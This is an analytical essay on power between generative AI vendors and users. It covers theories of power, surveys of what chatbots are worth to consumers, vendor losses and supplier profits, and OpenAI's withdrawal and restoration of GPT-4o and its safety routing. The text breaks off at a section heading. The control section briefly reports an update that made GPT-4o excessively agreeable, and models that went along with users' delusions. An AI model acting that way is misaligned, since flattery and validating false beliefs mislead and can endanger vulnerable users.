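# Power asymmetry between AI vendors and users: who captures the value of generative AI, and who meets its limits

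## Vendors, users and the kinds of power between them

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other material from instructions written in ordinary language. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build the most capable systems, and most people reach those systems only through services these companies run. The companies are vendors, meaning that they sell or give away access to systems they control. They set the price, decide which requests the systems will answer, and can change or end the service. Users are the people and organisations that rely on the systems.

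Critics who study technology and power think this arrangement is badly lopsided, with vendors collecting the benefits of generative AI and users receiving restricted products. The complaint combines two questions, who gains and who decides, and the answers can differ. A commuter may value a train ride at many times the fare and still have no say over the timetable. "Power asymmetry" concerns who decides, and means that one side can change the other's options much more than the reverse.

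### From chips to users

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?*, a summary of research by the economist Andrea Asoni and colleagues, divides the industry into five layers: chip manufacture, chip design, computing infrastructure, foundation models and applications. Chips go into data centres, whose owners rent out computing power over the internet ("the cloud"). Model developers use that power to train foundation models, which are large models that people can use for many tasks. Applications, including chatbots, are the last layer and apply a model to a particular task, such as drafting letters or answering a shop's customers. About 1,600 firms compete in applications, while very few control the layers nearest the chips.

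Several more decisions turn a trained model into a product. Burkhardt and Rieder (2024) describe the sequence in *Foundation models are platform models*. A developer first trains the model on an enormous and very general body of data, then trains it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples, often with people rating the answers, so that it behaves as the company wants. Guardrails then block or redirect some requests, and base prompts give the model standing instructions that shape every answer. The user's own instruction, the prompt, comes only after all of that. It can do a great deal, but only within limits that somebody else has already set.

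Vendors have suppliers of their own, some of them very powerful. *The Political Economy of AI as Platform* (van der Vlist, Helmond and colleagues, 2024) traces how Amazon, Microsoft and Google use their hold on cloud computing to draw other businesses into building on their services, through investments, partner programmes and online marketplaces. By 2023, Microsoft had reportedly put $13 billion into OpenAI, much of it as credit for Microsoft's own cloud. So a company that looks all-powerful to its subscribers may itself be quite dependent on its suppliers. Companies also expand into each other's markets. The chip designer Nvidia has moved into software for running models through acquisitions, and Microsoft and Amazon now design chips. Asoni and colleagues point out that such moves can increase competition as well as reduce it, since a firm that makes its own chips needs Nvidia less.

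Users fall into at least four groups, of which free users are by far the largest. OpenAI told reporters in December 2026 that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, which Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, calculates as roughly one in twelve. Individual subscribers pay for more than the free service offers; OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists three paid individual plans, Go, Plus and Pro. Business customers buy access for their staff. The December total combines individual and business subscribers, but OpenAI's figures for February 2026, which the Chinese report DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* repeats, were more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. Developers build their own products on a vendor's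 model. Their software sends requests to the model through an interface called an API, and they usually pay by the amount of text the model processes.

These users differ in bargaining power. A free user has almost nothing to withhold, since every answer uses the vendor's computing power and brings in no fee. A subscriber can stop paying, but losing one subscription among tens of millions matters little to the vendor. A bank that wants access for fifty thousand employees can ask for its own terms, while a ten-person firm will probably take the standard ones. Developers are skilled enough to compare models and switch between them, yet a whole company may depend on the model they picked. Burkhardt and Rieder ask what happens to such a company if the vendor restricts or discontinues the model, or copies the company's product and then raises prices for the company, now its competitor.

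### Three accounts of power

To call a vendor powerful leaves open what the power consists in. Three older theories help here, none of which had computers in view.

The political theorist Steven Lukes distinguishes three kinds of power by how visible they are. The most visible is the power to win an open conflict, as when a vendor retires a model that thousands of its customers have asked it to keep. The second is power over the agenda, which settles which questions come up for decision. A vendor uses this power when it lets subscribers choose between a cheap plan and an expensive one but never asks them which requests the model should refuse. The least visible is power over what people want or believe, which can prevent a conflict from arising. If users think the model refuses a request because of a technical limit, when it is following a rule the company wrote, they will not ask the company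 to change the rule.

That deepest kind is also the hardest to prove. When people accept an arrangement, an observer has to work out whether they have been misled or just like it. Mainstream economics avoids the problem by taking people's wants as given, and any estimate of what a chatbot is worth to its users rests on the same assumption. The political scientist James Scott, who studied slaves, serfs and other subordinate groups, thought that such people usually see their position clearly but hide their dissent. If he is right, customers may stay quiet because they see no point in complaining, rather than because they are content or deceived.

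Lukes describes what power does. For where it comes from, the most useful source is a sociologist, Richard Emerson. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling people or groups "powerful" as though power were a trait like height. The same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so power has to belong to the relation. His rule is that the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

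P(A over B) = D(B on A)
P(B over A) = D(A on B)

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants the things A controls, and falls with how easily B can get them elsewhere, including the money and effort needed to switch. A's power advantage is its power over B minus B's power over A. For example, a small translation agency that runs every draft through one vendor's API needs the output daily and would have to rework its software to switch, while its fees are a negligible share of the vendor's revenue, so the vendor's advantage is large. If two rivals offered an equally good model that required no rework, the vendor's power over the agency would drop sharply even though the vendor was as big and rich as before, so size is a poor guide to power. A vendor also has this kind of power before using it, because Emerson defines power as the resistance that A *could* overcome.

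Emerson's theory allows four ways to even out such a relation. B, the weaker party, can come to want A's goods less or can find other sources. A can come to value what B offers more highly, or can lose its alternatives to B, as happens when the weaker parties form a coalition. The last route matters for AI users because a vendor depends very little on any one subscriber but heavily on all of them together. Emerson separates these four from what he calls cost reduction, in which the weaker party adjusts its own values until the stronger party's demands stop hurting. A novelist who no longer thinks of writing the scenes that a model declines to help with has less to be annoyed about, but depends on the vendor as much as before. Emerson and Lukes agree that satisfaction can rise with no change in who holds the power.

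In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways the weaker party can respond when a service gets worse, exit and voice. A subscriber who thinks a chatbot's answers have deteriorated can cancel and go to a competitor (exit), or complain and try to get the company to fix the problem (voice). Exit is quick, but a company learns from a wave of cancellations only that something is wrong, while it can learn the reason from complaints.

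A credible threat to leave gives a complaint more weight, but easy exit also makes complaints rarer, because leaving is less trouble than arguing. In Hirschman's example of a declining public school, the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people who would have pressed it to improve. The same could happen to AI services. Developers who test a model's output every day will tend to notice a decline before casual users do, and if they leave for a rival, the casual users who stay lose their best-informed advocates.

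### How platform scholarship reached generative AI

The critics' view of AI vendors grew out of two decades of work on internet companies, much of it about the word "platform". In *The politics of 'platforms'*, Gillespie (2010) noted that YouTube began to call itself a "distribution platform" a few months after Google bought it in 2006. The dictionary senses he reviewed included a base for running software, a raised surface to stand on, a footing for further achievement and a politician's programme. He argued that they all suggest something flat and open that supports whoever steps onto it. The word suited YouTube because the company had three audiences with conflicting interests. Amateurs could understand it as a place to speak, advertisers as a place to sell, and professional media producers as a place to distribute their work. It also helped YouTube appeal to lawmakers, from whom the company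 wanted legal protection for hosting other people's expression and limited liability for what those people said. *The Platform Metaphor, Revisited* (Gillespie, 2017) found that the term had become so ordinary that people hardly noticed it was a metaphor. Helmond and van der Vlist (2024) still treat "platform" as primarily a metaphor.

Other writers focused on how platforms make money. Nick Srnicek, who wrote about "platform capitalism", described platforms as businesses that place themselves between groups of users and record their interactions. He argued that data is their raw material, and that they tend toward monopoly because each new user makes the service more attractive to the next. In Shoshana Zuboff's darker account of "surveillance capitalism", companies such as Google collect far more information about people's behaviour than they need to run the service. They use the excess to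 make predictions about those people, which they sell to advertisers and other businesses.

Burkhardt and Rieder extended this line of thought to generative AI by returning to an older meaning of "platform". In 2007, the investor Marc Andreessen complained that people were calling everything a platform, and proposed testing whether the thing could be programmed. Burkhardt and Rieder argue that a foundation model passes this test because a prompt is a kind of program that specifies how to turn an input into an output. A prompt also leaves the model unaltered, so millions of people can use the same model for different tasks at the same time.

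They identified three consequences. Users give the vendor a running record of what they want and where the model falls short, in more detail than search queries gave. Costs shift toward whoever trains the model, which favours wealthy companies. And people who build on a model cannot inspect it and would find it hard to replace, since a prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another. They thought the likely outcome was further monopolisation.

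The older theories fit generative AI unevenly. YouTube could say that it was hosting other people's videos, but a vendor whose model composes the answer has a much weaker claim to be neutral. Zuboff's account suits a service funded by advertising better than one with a hundred million paying customers. However, Burkhardt and Rieder quote Microsoft promising advertisers richer insight into what people intend, drawn from their conversations with its chatbot.

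The comparison with social media is weakest on network effects. People joined Facebook because their friends were there, and leaving meant leaving those friends behind. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday gets no direct benefit when their neighbours use it too. Asoni and colleagues make this point, as the Harvard Business School AI Institute reports. They add that vendors have good reason to charge because every answer uses computing power and energy, and that a newcomer can compete with a company that charges by offering a lower price, which is impossible when the product is free.

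Burkhardt and Rieder expected feedback from users to give large vendors a lasting advantage. Asoni and colleagues disagree, because they think conversations with a model are too complicated to feed the kind of self-improving loop that helped search engines get ahead of their rivals.

Asoni and colleagues also surveyed 323 business leaders in May 2025. Nearly 90 percent reported some use of generative AI in their organisations, and most used several vendors at once. In Emerson's terms, those organisations had alternatives and so were less dependent. This is decent evidence against an early monopoly, but the survey leaves out the free users who make up most of the public. A firm that uses one model for code and another for correspondence also has two vendors but not necessarily a substitute for either, and the researchers allow that firms may be choosing different models for different tasks.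 Three of the article's four authors work for Charles River Associates, a consultancy with a competition practice, though that does not make the figures wrong. Even so, the prediction of monopoly looks weaker for models than it did for social networks. It looks stronger for chips and cloud computing, which have few suppliers.

### The critical argument in six steps

Concern about vendors does not depend on monopoly alone. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, argue that generative AI can concentrate power in large companies because few other institutions have the resources to develop and deploy it, and that the stories people tell about the technology, the hype and the alarm alike, help to shift power too. (Mitra works at Microsoft.) They add that even a company that behaves responsibly becomes a tempting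 instrument for others, such as an autocratic government. Put together with the platform scholars' claims, the case against vendors comes to this:

1. Vendors decide what users get.
2. Vendors know more about their systems than users can find out.
3. Vendors shape what people expect of those systems.
4. Leaving a vendor is costly.
5. So vendors take most of the value, and users bear the limits.
6. This is unjust.

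Premises 1 and 3 are claims about power in Lukes's sense, and premise 4 is a claim about dependence in Emerson's sense. Premise 2 describes what economists call an information asymmetry. All four could be true to very different degrees for a free user, a bank and a developer, and each premise needs its own evidence.

The step to premise 5 is the weakest in the argument. A product may create a large total benefit while its maker captures only a small part of it. A vendor with complete control over its model can still leave most of the benefit to users if rivals force prices down or if it is spending investors' money to attract customers. Control leads to profit only where users would pay more rather than leave, so premise 5 depends heavily on premise 4, and the survey of business leaders gives some reason to doubt premise 4, at least for firms.

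Premise 6 needs a moral principle about which inequalities are wrong, and the first five premises do not supply one. It could be true even if premise 5 were false. Some philosophers hold that being at the mercy of another's power is objectionable even when the powerful party is generous. On that view, a vendor's power over its users would be objectionable even if the vendor gave nearly all the value away.

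Premise 5 should be tested first because economists can measure it. They can ask people how much money they would want in return for giving up a chatbot for a month, and compare the answer with what those people pay. The best estimates so far suggest that consumers gain far more than they pay. If those estimates hold up, they cast serious doubt on the claim that vendors take most of the value, and the claim that users bear the limits can't rely on it.

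## Value: who gains from generative AI, and how much

Suppose a student would pay up to $50 for a month with a chatbot, the subscription costs $20, and answering her questions costs the vendor $12. The month creates $38 of value, the difference between the $50 it is worth to her and the $12 it costs to provide. She keeps $30 of that, the difference between what she would have paid and what she did pay, which economists call consumer surplus. The vendor keeps the other $8 as profit. Its $20 of revenue overstates the value it captured, because $12 of that pays for computing.

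If her questions cost $25 to answer, she still gains $30, but her month of use creates only $25 of value. The vendor's investors cover the $5 difference. Customers can gain more value than a product creates as long as someone else is willing to lose money on it, and in 2026 investors are losing a lot of money on generative AI.

Whether vendors take most of the value depends on how their profits compare with what consumers and business customers gain beyond what they pay. Economists have estimated consumers' gain with some care, and recent figures exist for vendors' profits and losses, but nobody has measured businesses' gain nearly as well.

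### A price for giving up chatbots

Market prices measure little of what consumers gain from generative AI, since most users pay nothing. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults in March 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They set quotas to match the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and turned away anyone who had never used generative AI. They kept 1,908 responses after cleaning the data.

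The main question, answered yes or no, was whether the respondent would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. The researchers picked each person's sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

The answers measure willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which someone would give up a product they already have. This figure already accounts for the product's price because someone who gives up a paid product also stops paying for it, as Nguyen points out in *What is generative AI worth?*, the web page that tracks the survey results. The student would save her $20 subscription fee, so she should ask for only $30, which is her consumer surplus.

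A single yes or no says little about one person. Someone who refuses $50 wants more than that, but could want $51 or $5,000. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore fitted a curve through the shares of people who accepted each offer. They used a logit curve, a standard tool for yes-or-no choices:

share accepting an offer of p dollars = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b ln p))

The data determine a and b. The formula uses the logarithm of the offer, so doubling the offer from $10 to $20 changes the odds of acceptance by the same factor as doubling it from $100 to $200. The median, the offer that half of users would accept, was $11.48 a month. The mean, the area under the refusal curve between $0 and $500, was $124.50.

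To get a national total, the researchers needed the number of users. A separate survey had found that 56 percent of American adults used generative AI in late 2025, which makes 115.33 million people between 18 and 64. Then:

$124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 months = about $172 billion a year

The same sum with the median gives a very different answer:

$11.48 × 115.33 million users × 12 months = about $16 billion a year

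Total surplus equals the number of users times the mean, so the $16 billion, which is based on the median, is not a cautious version of the $172 billion. The median ignores how large the values above it are. If five users valued a chatbot at $1, $5, $11, $100 and $500, their combined surplus would be $617, while five times the median would be $55. The median does show that the typical user gains rather little, and that most of the $172 billion goes to a minority who gain a great deal.

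That minority uses the tools often. Frequency of use predicted valuations better than anything else the researchers recorded, and the median valuation was about $37 a month higher among regular users than among infrequent ones. People who used AI at work valued it more, as did men, older respondents and Asian respondents. Valuations were only weakly related to income and not clearly related to having a college degree.

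The value users place on generative AI has risen quickly. In a small survey of 502 people in December 2024, the median valuation was $0.52. In July 2025 the mean was $98 and the median $3.39 (the paper also gives $2.27), with a national total of $116 billion. Nguyen reports a total of $183 billion for July 2026, 58 percent more than a year earlier. Value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the latest growth came entirely from more people using the tools.

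### How much depends on the top of the curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues capped valuations at $500, although 12 percent of the people offered that much refused it. They call the cap conservative, which is fair because some people would surely want more, but it also strongly affects the average. At $500 each, that 12 percent would account for $60 of the $124.50 average. If the researchers spread the offers evenly, about 270 people saw the $500 offer and about 33 refused it. Chance alone could shift the refusal rate by about four percentage points in either direction, which would change the average by $20 a month per user. The researchers publish no margin of error for the mean.

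The curve adds to the uncertainty. The published mean and median together imply a curve on which 17 or 18 percent of users would refuse $500, but only 12 percent did. The curve also falls so slowly that the mean would be infinite without a cut-off. A cut-off of $200 would give a mean of roughly $65, and a cut-off of $1,000 would give roughly $200. The $172 billion figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate, since a figure half as large, or a larger one, would fit the evidence about as well.

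No one in the survey had to go a month without AI, and no one received any money, so respondents lost nothing by answering carelessly or defiantly. People also tend to ask more for giving up something they have than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had good reason to measure willingness to accept, since users already have these tools, but a person who wants $100 to stop using chatbots may refuse to pay $40 for a subscription, so the survey doesn't show how much a vendor could charge.

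The sample may also overrepresent keen users. A quarter of respondents had a paid subscription, some through an employer, while about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide pays. Much of the difference may be because Americans are richer than most of the world and the survey counted subscriptions to any AI tool. Still, the researchers acknowledge that people who answer online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than the general public.

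The total may also be too low, because it leaves out users over 64. Respondents may have forgotten the AI inside search engines and customer service, and they might want more than twelve times as much compensation to go without AI for a year as for a month.

The researchers say their estimate is not a full account of welfare and omits harms such as "digital addiction" and the loss of expertise. Their method would count addiction as a benefit, because a user who feels unable to stop would ask for more money to do so. It also leaves out harms to people other than the user, such as translators who lose work to chatbots.

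The survey still has value. Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, a company that measures businesses' use of AI, but the paper describes its question, offers, formula and limitations in enough detail for others to find its weak points. As the researchers argue, the rise over time is also more reliable than the level in any single round, because the same biases probably affected every round.

### Giving up one chatbot or all of them

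The survey asked about losing every AI tool at once, although the wording in the appendix is "any AI tool", which a hurried reader could take to mean either all of them or just one. Someone might want $200 to give up all chatbots for a month but nothing to give up ChatGPT if they could still use Gemini and Claude. The $172 billion therefore measures what people gain from the whole industry, not how much they rely on any one vendor.

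Respondents used 2.6 different products on average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuations between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and using several tools did not raise a person's valuation after adjusting for other factors. They take this as a possible sign that the average user could easily replace one tool with another.

If so, users depend on chatbots but not much on any particular vendor. They would move to a rival if one company raised its price, which helps explain how they can gain so much while paying so little. Switching may become harder later, which would let vendors take a larger share of the value.

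### Setting the gain against what vendors earn

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that consumers capture most of the welfare gains. They compare the American consumer surplus with $14.2 billion, their figure for the worldwide consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2025, excluding sales to businesses. If these figures are right, American consumers alone gained twelve times as much as these vendors collected from consumers worldwide.

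The $14.2 billion does not fit that description. It is a July 2025 forecast of that year's worldwide spending on generative AI models, made by the market research firm Gartner (2025). Nothing in the forecast limits it to consumers, and Gartner's analyst discussed it as spending by organisations. Gartner (2026) has since put the 2025 figure at about $13.0 billion and forecast $28.3 billion for 2026. Even the newer forecast looks too small for this purpose, because OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Gartner was presumably counting something narrower than vendors' total sales.

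A rougher comparison suggests that American users gain more from generative AI than OpenAI earns from consumers worldwide. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Its president says most of its revenue now comes from businesses (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026), so consumers and the advertisers who want to reach them bring in less than $25 billion a year. Even if the estimate of $183 billion for American users were seven times too high, they would still gain more than that. Google, Anthropic and others also collect money from consumers, which narrows the margin, but revenue overstates what vendors keep.

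The researchers' conclusion still holds for consumers, despite the faulty comparison. But it covers much less of the industry than it first appears to, because the survey measured what individuals gain, and vendors now earn much of their money from businesses. Consumer and business use also overlap. Almost half of the respondents used AI for work, and some may have been thinking of their jobs when they said what the tools were worth to them. If so, part of the "consumer" surplus is the value of an easier working day.

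### What innovators have usually kept

Economists would have expected consumers to gain more than firms. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated how much of the benefit of new technology went to the firms that introduced it. He counted only profit above the normal return for investment and risk. He named this profit after Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who made innovation central to the theory of growth.

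His model begins with an innovation that cuts the cost of making something from C0 to C1. The innovator keeps a fraction α of the saving, and buyers get the rest through a lower price:

new price = C1 + α(C0 − C1)

If the cost falls from $10 to $6 and the innovator's share of the saving (α) is 7 percent, the new price is $6.28. The innovator gains 28 cents on each sale and the buyer gains $3.72. Competitors then copy the idea, patents expire and better products arrive, so the innovator's share shrinks. If it shrank by 20 percent a year, it would be about 2.6 percent after five years.

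Nordhaus obtained his central figure of 7 percent by comparing profit margins with productivity growth in American nonfarm businesses between 1948 and 2001. He could not estimate the rate of decline from the same data, so he assumed a central figure of 20 percent based on how long firms kept renewing their patents. He concluded that innovators kept 2.2 percent of the benefit over the whole life of an innovation, with estimates ranging from 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

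An average across half a century of American business is weak evidence about any one industry. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), which summarizes the study, contrasts weather forecasting, where knowledge is public and nobody can charge much for it, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents may let firms keep a large fraction of the value they create. Generative AI has features of both. Many companies know how to build a chatbot, but few can afford to train a leading model, and a rival cannot simply copy a model that stays on its owner's computers.

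Price cuts suggest that competition is already reducing how much value vendors can keep. Anthropic's revenue grew between the second and third quarters of 2026, but lower prices on new models and discounts for large customers reduced it by about $600 million, according to the company's filing with US regulators, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

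Nordhaus's definition of profit also limits his result, because it excludes an ordinary return on investment. A vendor that earned only that return on several hundred billion dollars of data centres would capture nothing by his measure, even though it would be an enormous and profitable business. Critics who say that vendors "collect the benefits" may well be counting that return too.

### Losses for vendors, profits for suppliers

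Vendors do not currently earn even the ordinary return. The table gives the latest quarterly results for two vendors and two of the industry's main suppliers. The figure for OpenAI's revenue comes from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and the results for Amazon's cloud business come from Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). The chip designer Nvidia published its own results, for a quarter that ended on 25 October rather than 30 September.

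| Company | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Per dollar of revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion | −$10.9 billion | −$1.09 | The Information; Landymore |
| Anthropic | $17 billion | −$0.6 billion | −$0.03 | Nolan |
| Amazon Web Services | $46 billion | $17.8 billion | $0.39 | Xinhua |
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | $0.67 | Nvidia |

OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned. Its revenue grew by nearly half from the previous quarter, but its loss grew too, and the *Wall Street Journal* judged that the company "remains far off from profitability" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its advertising business, which started in February, was on course in August to bring in $1 billion a year, which is small compared with its losses.

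The operating loss comes to about $3 per month for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. This only roughly measures the subsidy, since the loss also includes research and the cost of serving businesses. It is small compared with the average of $124.50 that American users would want for giving up AI, but less so compared with the median of $11.48. If vendors had to cover their costs from consumers, heavy users would still get much more value than they paid for, while many occasional users might find the service no longer worth the price.

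Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter before returning to a loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Nolan notes that a charitable matching programme for employees added about $2 billion in non-cash charges. Without those charges and stock-based pay, the company made 15 cents on each dollar of revenue. Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes it had issued to investors.

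According to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic about $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58 cents of every dollar customers paid. Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on more computing and infrastructure.

The suppliers look like the clear winners. Nvidia's operating profit for one quarter was nearly three times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon's cloud division earned almost two-thirds of the company's $28.1 billion operating income (Amazon, 2026), although it also sells many services unrelated to AI.

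Much of Nvidia's profit comes from companies that are building data centres ahead of demand, rather than from people who use chatbots. Amazon expects to make $220 billion in capital investments this year, largely in AI data centres, and over the past twelve months it spent $42.4 billion more cash than its business brought in. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in a single quarter (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Shareholders and lenders are funding these investments in the hope that users will eventually pay for them.

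Investors can also gain from an AI company before it makes a profit. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded a pretax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake in Anthropic. Such gains depend on how much other investors expect Anthropic to earn, and they may disappear if it doesn't earn that much. Company accounts also don't include the value of users' conversations, which vendors may use to improve their models.

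### Business customers

The available surveys ask managers whether generative AI has paid off, and the answers vary widely. *The AI Value Levers* (Schatsky, 2026), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, brings together several of these surveys. No one has asked a representative sample of companies how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI.

A team at MIT reported in 2025 that 95 percent of companies that had invested in generative AI got no return. Later that year, researchers at the Wharton School and the consultancy GBK Collective found that 74 percent of respondents reported a positive return. Among companies with at least $2 billion in revenue, the figure was 57 percent. One of the Wharton study's authors told Schatsky that the numbers were best read as a "vibe", probably closer to people's impressions than to an objective financial measure.

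Three consulting firms reported figures in between. McKinsey found that 39 percent of companies had seen some effect on operating profit, usually less than 5 percent of it. Boston Consulting Group found that 40 percent were getting material value. In Deloitte's survey, 40 percent reported lower costs and 20 percent reported higher revenue. All three firms asked about AI in general, including older systems that predict customer demand or detect fraud, so their results are even weaker evidence about chatbots.

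Schatsky also interviewed thirty executives he found through his professional network. They discussed 22 uses of generative AI that they considered successful. In 91 percent of these, the software took over tasks that workers used to do. He did not ask what the projects cost or earned, and some of the companies had not worked that out. One software firm, Predii, spent a year developing an AI search tool for car repairers because its customers were demanding AI features.

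Generative AI can create a lot of value even when the businesses that buy it earn a low return. Envisioning, a consulting firm in Schatsky's report, used AI to cut the time it spent on research, realised that the research was becoming a commodity, and began giving it to some clients free. It charges for live sessions with executives instead. When every competitor can buy the same tool, businesses tend to pass the savings on to their customers, much as Nordhaus's model would predict, and a survey of managers at those businesses would miss the customers' gain.

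Companies' spending is probably better evidence of generative AI's value than what managers say about it, and that spending has risen sharply. Schatsky quotes an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Caijing reports that Anthropic's "net revenue retention" was about 900 percent, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. Firms do not usually increase their spending like this on a product they think is useless, though they can all be wrong together, and some are buying out of fear that their rivals will get ahead. The surveys in Schatsky's collection date from 2025 or the first weeks of 2026, before most of this growth.

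### What remains of the claim about value

Vendors do not currently take most of the value when consumers use generative AI, unless the Stanford survey is wrong by a much larger factor than its known faults suggest. Nobody knows how the value divides between vendors and businesses. Some companies almost certainly pay for tools that return less than they cost, and the critics are right about those customers. Others spend more every quarter, probably because they gain by it. The evidence is weakest for business customers, who spend the most and provide a growing share of vendors' revenue.

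A narrower version of premise 5 holds up better. Suppliers of chips and computing power take most of the industry's current profit. Consumers keep most of what they gain, and a minority of heavy users get most of that gain. Vendors are spending heavily in the hope of a larger share later.

None of these numbers show whether users bear the limits, which is the other half of the premise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people to compare the chatbots they have with having no chatbots. Their method would give a large surplus even if vendors were holding back a far more useful product, because they didn't ask what that product would be worth. A novelist might want $200 a month to give up her chatbot and still be worse off because it refuses to write some scenes.

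A large surplus also makes users more dependent in Emerson's sense, since willingness to accept measures how much they want what vendors control. Regular users who would refuse $500 to give up generative AI gain the most from it and would lose the most if access ended or the tools got worse.

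## Control: changing and withdrawing models that people rely on

The surveys that estimated the monetary value of chatbots compared having them with having none. Users rarely face that choice, because the vendor usually changes the chatbot rather than withdrawing it.

A vendor controls a service when it can change it without the agreement of the people who already use it. The vendor can change the default model, which versions people can pick and how a version behaves, and it can decide when to withdraw a version.

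Someone who installed a word processor from a disc in 2005 could use that copy for as long as they had a computer that would run it. The publisher could stop fixing bugs or release a successor, but it could not remove the old copy. A chatbot subscriber has no copy of the model, which runs on computers that the vendor owns or rents. This is more a choice about distribution than a fact about the technology. On 5 August 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI released two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. People who downloaded them can still run the same files. Two days later, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a much more popular model, from ChatGPT, and its users had no copy they could keep running.

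This kind of control can also protect users. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, a fault researchers call sycophancy, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. If people had installed it on their own machines, many would have kept using the faulty version.

### A removal and a return

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew eight older models from ChatGPT without notice, including GPT-4o. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reported at the time that each account lost the older models when it received GPT-5, and that conversations started with them reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers who paid for GPT-4o through the API kept access to it.

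OpenAI wanted to remove a confusing menu of models. Many people had stayed with the default and never tried the stronger models listed beside it. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, argued that users had long asked the company to choose for them: "They're coming for a product, not a set of models" (quoted in *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*). According to Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*, he indicated that the reason was simplicity rather than cost.

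OpenAI replaced the menu with a router, software that reads each request and picks a model to answer it. Fortune (2025) explained that GPT-5 was a group of models, some weaker and cheap to run, others stronger and expensive. The router spared users from choosing a model, but it also let OpenAI decide how much computing power to use on each question, and a company with large losses has an obvious incentive to use less. On launch day the router broke for several hours, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025).

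Users protested on Reddit and X, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. A day after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers on the $20 Plus plan. By 12 August it was in the menu for every paying tier, including the business and education plans that VentureBeat lists. Free users did not get it back. Altman said OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep the model, and promised "plenty of notice" before removing it again.

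### Choosing one model and getting another

Within a month, OpenAI announced a change that would limit the choice the restored menu gave users. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they had followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

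Testing began in late September, and users noticed before OpenAI explained it. Turley then said, in a statement that Willison (2025) preserves, that the router acted on single messages, that it covered "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder pointed out that that scope was much broader than the "acute distress" of the first announcement. Users could not turn the router off. One called the model menu "basically UI theater" in a post that TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes.

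OpenAI had serious reasons to override users' choice of model. ChatGPT models had repeatedly gone along with users' delusions, and the company faced a wrongful-death lawsuit over a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT (Bellan, 2025, *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*). Overriding the choice is easy to defend when a user is in crisis and may be in no state to pick the right model, but harder to defend for every emotional topic, which could include a widower reminiscing about his wife or a novelist writing a funeral scene.

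Users later regained some choice over which model they used, but not over switching for safety reasons. The Decoder reported that around March 2026 OpenAI restored a menu of versions and made automatic switching between fast and slow models optional. In September 2026 OpenAI ended this switching for Plus and Pro subscribers, but its *ChatGPT release notes* say that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes".

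### The second retirement

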